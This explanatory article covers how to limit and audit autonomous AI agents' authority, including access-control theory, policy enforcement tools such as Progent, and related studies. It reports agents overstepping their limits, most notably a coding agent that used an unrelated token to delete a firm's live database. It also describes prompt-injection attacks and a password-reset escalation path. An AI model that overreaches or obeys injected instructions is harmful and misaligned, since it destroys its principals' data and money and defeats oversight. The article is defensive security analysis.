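# Limiting an autonomous agent's authority and checking the possible outcomes of its actions

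## What an agent's authority is, and what it means to check outcomes

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions with little or no human direction of each step. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It can go wrong by misreading what the principal wants, making an ordinary mistake, or being misled by a third party. A guardrail is any check that can block, change or hold one of the agent's actions. One broad kind of guardrail limits what the agent can do, including which programs it can use, with what inputs, and how often. The other works out, before an action runs, what that action might lead to.

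### The agent loop and the invoice-paying agent

Most current agents are built around a language model. The software developer Simon Willison defines such an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it similarly. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model works through it by calling one tool after another. A tool is another program, such as a web browser, a search function or a payment service.

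The model only produces output. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation and return the result to the conversation. This request, known as a tool call, consists of a tool name and arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of work, in which the application runs the code.

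An agent that pays a firm's invoices might have four tools: read_inbox returns new messages, read_ledger returns the firm's record of orders and payments, pay(recipient, amount) transfers money, and delete_record removes an entry from the ledger. The finance manager writes, "Pay the invoices that fall due this week." The model calls read_inbox and gets an invoice for $4,200 from a timber supplier. It calls read_ledger and finds a matching order with no payment against it. It then calls pay with the supplier's name and the amount. The surrounding software makes the transfer and returns a confirmation, which the model reads before it turns to the next invoice or stops.

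Ordinary code can inspect the call between the request and the transfer, and most of the guards on an agent run at that point. The loop is also vulnerable because whatever a tool returns is added to the same text as the manager's instruction, so an email reading "our bank details have changed, use this account" reaches the model in much the same form as a real order. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Telling the model to ignore all instructions it comes across would not work because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, even a tool's documentation is useful only insofar as it changes what the agent does.

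### Permission, authority and authorisation

The invoice agent has permission to call pay and the authority to empty the account, but its principal authorised it only to pay certain invoices in a certain week.

The distinction between permission and authority comes from work on operating systems. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro define a program's permissions as what it may do to the objects it can access directly, and its authority as all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he never had permission. Likewise, an agent's authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs, credentials and people.

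The agent's authority exceeds its permissions in two ways here, through repeated calls and through indirect effects. If the account holds $10,000 and the bank caps each transfer at $5,000, the agent can't empty the account with one call but can with two. For an indirect effect, suppose a separate program checks the ledger every night and pays any order that has no payment recorded against it. The agent can make that program pay a supplier a second time, without calling pay itself, by using delete_record to remove the entry for the first payment.

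For this reason, removing a permission may change nothing important. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and identifies which of them several coding agents could bring about under different settings. One agent, OpenCode, has a Plan setting that restricts the built-in file-editing tool but leaves the command line, which the agent can also use to edit files. OpenCode could bring about the same 537 outcomes under Plan as under the ordinary Build setting. In Google's Gemini CLI, the Plan setting removes the command line too, and the count fell from 552 to 76.

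The exact extent of a program's authority is hard to determine because it depends on how other programs behave. Miller and Shapiro accept a conservative bound, which can reliably rule out an effect but otherwise shows only that the effect may be possible. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and several such bounds. Producing the list for a real agent is a separate task.

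Authorisation is what the principal wanted done. An action outside it is overreach, whether or not it does harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing she needed, but she had asked only for suggestions. In another case, an agent is asked to diagnose a programming error and is allowed to consult a forum. It finds the right fix, but in the process it posts sensitive code to the forum under the user's name. To catch such cases, Zhang and colleagues score task completion and overreach separately. They found overreach in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

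Part of the trouble is that authorisation can be imprecise. An access-control list specifies exactly what a program may do, but with an instruction like "pay the invoices that fall due this week", it is unclear whether the agent should pay an invoice that has no matching order or one that the firm disputes. The manager may not have thought about those cases. Authorisation can also be broader than permission, as when the manager wants a misspelt name in the ledger corrected and the agent has no tool that can do it. The agent then fails at the task, which usually does less harm than an unauthorised action.

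Lawyers use "authority" differently. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a human agent has actual authority when the principal confers it, expressly or by implication, and ostensible authority when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably rely on it. Actual authority is close to "authorisation" as used here, and neither legal term covers everything an agent is technically able to do.

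### Least privilege, refusal by default and the reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. Three of them underlie nearly every limit on an agent.

Least privilege requires each program and user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. An agent that pays invoices needs only read_inbox, read_ledger and pay, so it should not have delete_record. Removing delete_record blocks the route through the nightly program, but not the one through repeated payments.

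Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether the principle means least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously. They compare two Unix commands that both copy one file to another. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names. Since the user might have typed any names, the program has to run with access to all the user's files. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs access to nothing else. The invoice agent's pay tool works like cp. It accepts any recipient and any amount, so an agent with exactly the permissions its task needs can still have far more authority than the task needs.

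Under refusal by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults", a system grants access only where a rule permits it. They argue for this design because a mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through and may go unnoticed for months. If an update to the payment software adds a fifth tool that changes suppliers' bank details, a list of permitted tools already blocks the agent from using it.

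Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had failed to thrive. This is a problem for agents, because a limit on an agent's authority does little good if some actions bypass it.

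Agents also make least privilege harder to apply. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can declare in advance what access it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with the instruction "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers track their work). The agent should have access only to that issue and its comment box, but nobody can specify this before the user gives the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different privileges. By then it has read text from strangers, which could influence any new policy based on the agent's context.

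A description of the component that does the checking predates Saltzer and Schroeder's paper by three years. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. Anderson set three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with the mechanism;
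- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The HIS 635, a mainframe of the period, missed all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor during that time, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

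An agent's reference monitor is a component outside the agent that every tool call must pass through. It applies the policy, the written rules on which actions to allow, refuse or hold for approval. The language model is poorly suited to this role because the same prompt can produce different outputs. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor which correctly refuses 99% of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1% to exploit. Even a sound monitor needs calls that show what the agent is doing. A payment call includes a recipient and an amount, but an agent that operates a bank's website by mouse and keyboard sends only clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to write sensible rules for those.

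### Why one action has many outcomes

A policy of this kind applies to the call itself. Predicting what the call will lead to is harder, because a single call can have many different outcomes. Suppose the agent is about to pay the timber supplier $4,200 from the account holding $10,000. It does not know whether a colleague has already paid this invoice with a company card. The transfer may settle at once or stall at the bank, and the landlord may or may not collect $6,000 in rent tonight. These three uncertainties (an unknown present state, chance, and another actor's behaviour) give eight combinations, three of which are bad. If the transfer settles and the landlord collects the rent, the account is overdrawn by $200, whether or not the colleague had paid. If the transfer settles, the colleague had paid, and the landlord does not collect the rent, the firm pays the invoice twice but does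 not overdraw the account.

The outcome set of an action is the set of all states that could follow it, given what is unknown or random. Write *B* for the set of present states consistent with what the checker knows, and Next(*s*, *a*) for the states that could follow action *a* in state *s*, with chance and other actors included. Then

Out₁(*B*, *a*) = the union of Next(*s*, *a*) over every state *s* in *B*.

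This looks one step ahead, and one step is often too few. Say the transfer stalls and no confirmation comes back. Nothing bad has happened yet. But the agent may try again, both transfers may settle, and $8,400 has gone to pay a bill of $4,200. The agent's own later choices are thus a fourth source of uncertainty, and to include them the check has to look further:

Outₖ₊₁(*B*, *a*) = the union of Outₖ(Out₁(*B*, *a*), *a*′) over every action *a*′ open to the agent.

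A check's horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead. With a horizon of *h*, a strict check rejects *a* if any of the sets from Out₁ to Outₕ contains a state that the principal has ruled out. A more lenient check also takes into account how probable those states are, but the sets alone don't give those probabilities.

Checking over a longer horizon catches more outcomes but takes more computation. If we ignore the arguments of each call and assume that every call has four possible results and can be followed by any of the agent's four tools, a given first call from two possible present states leads to 8 paths at one step, 128 at two and 524,288 at five. An agent's authority is roughly the set of all states it could bring about by any sequence of calls, starting with any action and continuing for any number of steps. Outcome sets also include events the agent doesn't cause, such as the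 rent.

### Why each kind of guard needs the other

A limit on actions can be enforced without predicting their outcomes. A rule that caps each payment at $5,000 and allows payments only to listed suppliers holds no matter how badly the agent misunderstands its task or how cleverly an email misleads it. But the rule is the same in all circumstances, so it allows the agent to pay the timber supplier's $4,200 invoice and then pay the same invoice again.

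Circumstances can also change while the agent stays the same. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a trading agent that its operators have tested under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can make those assumptions false without any change to the model, its tools or its credentials. The agent's permissions are then still valid, but the reason for granting them no longer holds. Shajari proposes tying the agent's authority to the evidence that supports it, so that when the evidence lapses, the agent must take smaller positions, get human approval, or only make recommendations.

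An outcome check can take such circumstances into account, and it would catch the second payment to the timber supplier as long as the ledger is up to date. But if its information about the present or its prediction of what follows is wrong, it can approve a harmful action with no sign of trouble. Limits on the agent's authority make the prediction easier. If the agent has no delete_record tool and can pay only listed suppliers, the check has far fewer later choices to consider, and a mistaken prediction can do less damage. Limits can also stop overreach that a check for harm would miss. Deleting the promotional emails led to no state that most people would call bad, so only a rule against deleting would have stopped the agent.

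The system also has to check the agent's authority and the possible outcomes of an action at the point where the action takes effect. Shajari describes an order that a system approves and places in a queue. Before a worker submits it, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. If the worker relies on the earlier approval, it will act on an authorisation that no longer holds. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered checks of this kind. Shajari proposes stamping each approval with the version number of the agent's authority at the time, then comparing it with the current version when the order takes effect. In tests with a simulated broker, a gateway built this way rejected stale orders. The same problem can arise with the invoice agent. If the monitor consults the ledger when the agent lists its payments on Monday, but the transfers go out on Friday, the check will miss any card payment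 a colleague makes to the timber supplier in between.

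## Listing everything an agent can do

Before a firm can limit its agent's authority, it has to find out what that authority includes. The easiest part is listing the agent's permissions, and computer scientists have had a standard form for such a list since the early 1970s.

### The access matrix and its two readings

Butler Lampson's access matrix, which he described in 1971, has a row for every subject (a person or program that acts) and a column for every object, such as a file or an account. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has over the object. For the firm with the invoice agent, part of the matrix might look like this:

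| | Mailbox | Ledger | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | read, send | read, edit | pay, change settings |
| Invoice agent | read | read, delete entries | pay |
| Nightly payment program | none | read | pay |

Systems rarely store the whole table. Many store it by column, so each object has an access list of the subjects that may use it. Others store it by row, so each subject holds a list of capabilities. A capability works like a key, because the system honours it without looking up who presents it. An API token works in much the same way. It is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to show that it may use the service.

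*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls it a myth that access lists and capabilities are equivalent. According to a Purdue University lecture on the paper, both can represent the same access matrix at a given moment, but the matrix changes differently under each. Adding someone to an object's access list requires control over that list, whereas the holder of an API token can give someone else a copy.

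An auditor needs the agent's row of the matrix, which is hard to get whether the matrix is stored as access lists or as tokens. With access lists, the auditor has to check the list of every service the agent might reach, and the agent may not appear under its own name. If it logs in to the bank with the finance manager's password, for example, the bank's list shows only the manager. With tokens, the auditor has to find every copy, and copies can end up in old files, emails and chat logs. Some services keep no list. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet, which found that 40.55% exposed tools without any authentication. An agent with network access can use those tools even though nobody gave it permission.

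### How a short list of permissions can open a bank account

Even a complete row would understate what the agent can cause, as Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority implies. The row covers only the first step of each path, so it leaves out what the agent can do through the nightly payment program.

Longer paths are harder to spot. Suppose the firm gives the invoice agent another tool, open_page, which loads web pages and fills in forms, so that the agent can download invoices from suppliers' websites. Suppose also that the bank sends password resets to the mailbox the agent reads. The agent could then do the following:

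1. It opens the bank's public login page and requests a password reset for the finance manager.
2. The bank emails a reset link to the mailbox.
3. The agent calls read_inbox and gets the link.
4. It opens the link and sets a new password.
5. It logs in as the manager and can do whatever she can, which may include raising the $5,000 cap on transfers.

The agent's row never contained "change settings" for the bank account. An auditor can find the path by writing down rules of the form "whoever can do *p* and *q* can also do *r*" and applying them repeatedly. Let *A*₀ be the set of things the agent can do directly. Then

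*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ together with every *r* whose conditions are all in *A*ₙ.

The auditor stops when a round adds nothing new, which always happens eventually if there are only finitely many things to add. In the example, *A*₀ contains reading the mailbox and opening web pages. Neither alone gives access to the bank account, so an auditor who considered each tool separately would miss the path that uses both. Removing either tool would close this path, as would having the bank also require a code from the manager's phone.

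The result depends on the rules, and each rule is a claim about how some program or person behaves. If the auditor doesn't know that the bank sends resets by email, the account will not appear in the list. A cautious auditor can assume that every program may do anything its permissions allow. Miller and Shapiro call this an arrangement-only bound, because it depends on how permissions are arranged and not on how programs behave. Under that assumption, the nightly program might pay anyone. If the auditor reads its code and finds that it pays only orders in the ledger, the bound gets tighter, because the agent can use the program to pay an existing order twice but not to pay a stranger.

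### Why no general procedure can decide whether a right can leak

The procedure above works because the set of possible facts is finite. But real systems also let subjects create files, accounts and programs, and hand out rights over them. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can spread.

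Their model consists of an access matrix, a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Each command first tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they all are, it carries out a fixed sequence of basic operations, with no loops. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command for sharing files might be "if *owner* has the right *own* over *file*, enter *read* into the cell for *friend* and *file*".

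A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are harmless, such as when an owner shares a file on purpose, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe.

The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. It works as follows:

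- Each tape cell becomes a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which keeps the cells in order.
- A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that represents the machine's current state.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command. Suppose the machine, on reading *X* in state *q*, writes *Y*, moves left and enters state *p*. The command tests for *X* and *q*, deletes both, enters *Y* in the same place and enters *p* on the subject to the left.
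- When the machine moves past the last cell used so far, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can run at any point, so the matrix reproduces each step of the machine exactly. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary matrix is safe. Harrison and colleagues add that for at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

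An auditor usually has a narrower question, such as whether a given agent can obtain a specific right over a given account. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this question is also undecidable.

### Restricted systems and the take-grant model

The 1976 theorem rules out a single algorithm that decides, for every system, whether a right will leak. Many particular systems are still decidable, and Harrison and colleagues identified two classes of them themselves. Miller and Shapiro note that people often misread the theorem as saying that the question can never be decided.

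In the first class, every command performs a single basic operation. The problem is then decidable, but it is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. Tripunitara and Li found that the original proof wrongly ignored deletions, and they repaired it without changing the result. This class is too restricted for most purposes. For example, no single command can create a file and record who owns it.

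In the second class, commands cannot create anything. The matrix then has finitely many possible states, so an algorithm could in principle check them all, but the problem is complete for polynomial space and probably takes exponential time as well. If commands can create things but not delete them, the question remains undecidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

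Jones, Lipton and Snyder had more success in the same year by studying one particular set of rules. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security*, describes their system as one where security is decidable in time linear in the size of the system. This became known as the take-grant model. It represents the matrix as a graph, with an arrow from one node to another for each set of rights, and has four rules:

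- **Take:** if P has the *take* right over Q, P can copy any right that Q has.
- **Grant:** if P has the *grant* right over Q, P can give Q any right that P has.
- **Create:** P can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** P can give up rights that it has.

If every node is an active subject, P can obtain a right over an object exactly when some node already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows links P to that node. An ordinary graph search can check this.

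The direction of the arrows doesn't affect whether a right can spread. Suppose P can take from Q and can read the ledger, while Q has no rights over P. Q can create a folder and hold both take and grant rights over it. P takes from Q the right to grant to the folder, then gives the folder the right to read the ledger. Q takes that right from the folder. This needs P's help, so the model shows how far a right could spread if everyone on the chain cooperated.

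Some everyday arrangements resemble a take right. For example, an agent that can read a folder of API tokens can in effect take whatever rights those tokens carry.

### What this means for an audit

The theorem matters most when an agent can change the rules or add to the system. If the invoice agent can't create accounts, issue tokens or share files, an auditor can list the relevant facts and apply the rules until no new facts appear. But an agent with a command line can write and run new programs, and no finite list of commands will cover what those programs might do. The auditor can still get a reliable upper bound by assuming the agent can reach everything its user account can reach. That bound may be much too large to be useful, and the remedy then is to give the agent an account with fewer permissions.

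People complicate the analysis further. The finance manager could tell the agent her bank password, so an audit that includes her will find that the agent might get into the account. Treating her as a trusted subject and removing her from the matrix avoids this trivial answer. But an agent's authority includes what it can bring about through people, and removing her assumes that the agent can't persuade or trick her into helping.

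Another way to audit an agent is to start with the outcomes. Chen and colleagues did this with their list of 599 outcomes, and also recorded the smallest groups of participants who could bring each one about. Participants include the agent, its user and any second model that reviews its requests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex could bring about 597 of the outcomes in the settings that require approval and all 599 in its Full Access setting. The totals are almost equal, but in the approval settings 279 of the 597 outcomes needed a reviewer as well as the agent, while with Full Access the agent could bring about every outcome alone. The method's weakness is that it can only test for outcomes someone has already thought of.

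### Labelling tools by their effects

Wei and Xiong argue that principals should grant authority as a set of effects: what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. They note that permission to use a tool called mail.send does not specify which mail the agent may send. Reading and sending need separate entries. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Wei and Xiong propose attaching a description of effects to each tool and checking it again whenever the tool changes. They have not yet measured how well their scheme works in practice.

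Somebody has to write those descriptions, and agents may have hundreds of tools from many developers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether a language model could label tools this way. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Three people independently labelled 120 of the tools, including many ambiguous or high-stakes ones. They recorded what each tool can do (for example, read, delete, send or spend), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.

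The model, Claude Sonnet 5, received each tool's name, description and input format, the same information the human labellers had. Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. Its full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0% of these 100 tools. It got the main action right for 90.0%, so most of its errors concerned secondary effects. Across all 120 tools, the model matched the human labels exactly for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching on the descriptions.

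A secondary effect can be the one an auditor needs to know about. When Yan simulated rules that banned each kind of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped and blocked 4% of the tools that they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the first figure to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. This caught only some of the model's mistakes because the model was confident about many of them. When Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

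Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. In Yan's user study, people also approved most of the overreach that got through rules based on such categories. The human labellers worked from descriptions and never ran the tools, so a misleading description could fool them as well as the model. Even perfect labels would describe only one tool at a time. A labeller would correctly mark read_inbox as a tool that reads personal messages, but couldn't tell from its description that some of those messages can reset the bank password.

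### Finding privileges that a task does not need

An audit can also compare what an agent does with what its task requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that teach an agent a particular job. One real skill, deep-work, tracks a user's working sessions and charts them. It also instructs the agent to send the report, along with details of the user's computer and command history, to an outside Telegram account.

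Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report to Telegram is fine if the user asked for that. SkillScope therefore tests each suspicious action against particular tasks, in four steps:

1. It builds a graph of everything the skill's instructions and code might do, and a language model picks out actions that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. It follows the paths in the graph that lead to each suspicious action and writes user requests that would trigger them.
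3. It runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the suspicious action removed.
4. A language model judges whether the user's request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

SkillScope counts an action as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. Among 200 skills labelled by people, it found 95 of the 100 that were over-privileged and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. When Wu and colleagues had a language model judge each skill's text instead of running the tasks, SkillScope found only 82 and wrongly flagged 25.

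They then applied it to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found over-privileged actions in 6,590, or nearly 10%. They checked a sample of these by hand and confirmed about 94% of the findings. The excessive actions came from written instructions in 5,541 skills and from code in 1,498, with some skills in both groups. A security tool that scans only code would therefore miss most of these skills.

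SkillScope finds privileges that a skill uses without needing them. It is much less useful for finding privileges that an agent has but hasn't used, because it can examine only actions that appear in the skill's files or in a test run. For example, it might miss an access token in a nearby file.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent used such a token to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential.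 It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found an API token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a deletion request. The volume contained the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent found a Railway API token that was stored on the user's machine and had access to the whole account, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) describes a "long-lived account-scoped token", and Crane also calls it a Railway token. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud service, which contradicts Railway's own statements.

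PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could delete volumes. An access matrix would have shown that the agent could read the project's files and run commands. The deletion followed the same kind of path as the password reset: the agent could read a file, the file contained a token, and the token could delete the database. Labelling the agent's tools would not have revealed this, because a command-line tool has the same description whether or not the disk holds a token. To find this path, PocketOS would have had to search every file the agent could read for credentials and find out from each provider what those credentials could do.

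Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be saved, and believed that the latest usable backup was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that this choice wasn't clear when creating a token. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the live database. But Abdelwahab only describes limits on how much of an account a token covers, and never says that these tokens restrict which operations the holder can perform. If PocketOS needed the token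 to manage domains for its live service, a token limited to that service's project might still have been able to delete the project's data.

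## Limiting single actions and enforcing the limits outside the model

A firm that restricts which accounts and projects an agent can reach still has to check individual tool calls, including their arguments, to control what the agent does there.

### One payment through a policy check

The invoice agent's policy could allow read_inbox and read_ledger with any arguments, leave out delete_record, and have one rule for payments:

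*Allow pay(recipient, amount) when recipient is on the supplier list and amount is at most 5,000.*

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that enforces rules of this form. If the agent requests pay("Oakley Timber", 4200), Progent handles the call as follows:

1. It collects the policy's rules for the tool named pay.
2. It puts the call's arguments into each rule's conditions. Here it checks whether Oakley Timber is on the supplier list and whether 4,200 is at most 5,000.
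3. It goes through rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and follows the first one whose conditions all hold.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

The payment rule applies, so the call goes through unchanged. Suppose an email then tricks the agent into requesting pay("J. Marsh", 4200). J. Marsh is not a listed supplier, so no rule applies and Progent blocks the payment. By default, Progent then sends the agent an error message explaining the refusal in place of the tool's result, but it can instead stop the agent or ask the user what to do. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same decision.

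A list of permitted tool names would have let both payments through, because both use the `pay` tool. Removing `pay` from the list would stop the agent from doing its job. Many agents run with nothing stricter than such a list. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent gets, but none checks the arguments of each call against fixed rules. In a demonstration, LangChain's default setup ran an unauthorised payout that a gate with argument checks refused. *AC4A* (2026) describes the same all-or-nothing access to online services and web pages. It proposes arranging each application's resources in a hierarchy, like folders in a file system, and granting permissions over parts of it.

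### How Progent writes and updates its rules

A fixed payment rule suits an agent with one job, but the permissions a general assistant needs change with each task and can change partway through. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. It then learns that Alice wants a summary of recent messages posted to the workplace chat service Slack, so it now needs to read other mail and post there.

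Progent has a language model write the policy and revise it as the agent works. The model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has received any outside text. After each tool call, a model decides whether that call could justify changing the policy. It decides without reading the call's result, which might contain an injected instruction. If the model decides that the call could justify a change, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

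An attacker can influence that proposal, so Progent compares it with the current policy before applying it. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and otherwise it is a widening. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds widenings for approval.

These sets can be far too large to list, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can make a logical formula true. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If the model proposes to allow only payments of exactly $4,200 to Oakley Timber, no such arguments exist, so the change is a narrowing. If the model proposes to raise the cap to $6,000, the new policy would allow a $5,500 payment to Oakley Timber that the old one would not, so the change needs approval.

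Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement and prove it. It holds even if an injected instruction completely misleads the model that writes the updates. But the solver can't distinguish a legitimate widening from a malicious one. In the Slack example, the permission to post the summary needs approval, and so would a permission to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Narrowing can also do harm, because a misleading email could lead the model to remove a permission the task needs, and restoring it would need approval as a widening.

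### What the Progent tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as without Progent. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, powered the agents and wrote the policies.

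In these main tests, Progent automatically approved every update that widened the policy, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore never stopped anything, and the whole improvement came from the rules that the model wrote and Progent enforced. The initial policy, with no updates, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every widening gave the lowest rate of any fully automatic setting. The rate was zero when a person reviewed the policies, but that test assumed the reviewer would always reject a malicious recipient. Approval would have taken little of the reviewer's time, since only 6% of updates were widenings.

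Most of these tests used attacks that weren't designed specifically to beat Progent. When Shi and colleagues injected text telling the model to loosen the policy, and again approved every change that loosened it, attacks succeeded only slightly more often. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different but genuine hotel. No rule about tool calls would catch these, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

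### Instructions in the prompt compared with outside enforcement

Writing the limits into the agent's instructions would be simpler. Uppala (2026) tested this approach in *Prompts Don't Protect*, using 507 tools in areas such as payments, messaging and analytics. Each of the 200 tasks was designed to get an agent that works in one area to use a tool from another. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

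Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model had the tools from both areas and no guidance. In the second, it had the same tools, a list of the ones it was authorised to use, and an instruction to use no others. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) removed the unauthorised tools from the list of available tools before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

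| Model | No guidance | Instructions | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The first column shows little about disobedience, since nobody had told the models which tools were off limits. The paper's abstract wrongly applies that column's range of 48% to 68% to models "explicitly instructed not to" use those tools. The range for models given that instruction is 4% to 37%.

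Even that range may overstate the rate in ordinary use, because Uppala forced the models to pick a tool every time. A further test let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their authorised tools could not satisfy. With instructions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of these requests, but Qwen did so for only 35% and Llama for 13%. Two of the three models are also small. Still, instructions did not bring the rate to zero for any model in the main test, and a model's general ability did not indicate how well it would comply.

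The proxy's 0% follows from its design. A model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list, and if it makes up a tool name, the proxy checks the call again before passing it on. This holds only if every tool is labelled with the right area, the system that issues agents' identities is sound, and the agent can't pass the job to another agent with broader permissions. The proxy also doesn't check a call's arguments, so an agent authorised for payments could refund any amount to anyone.

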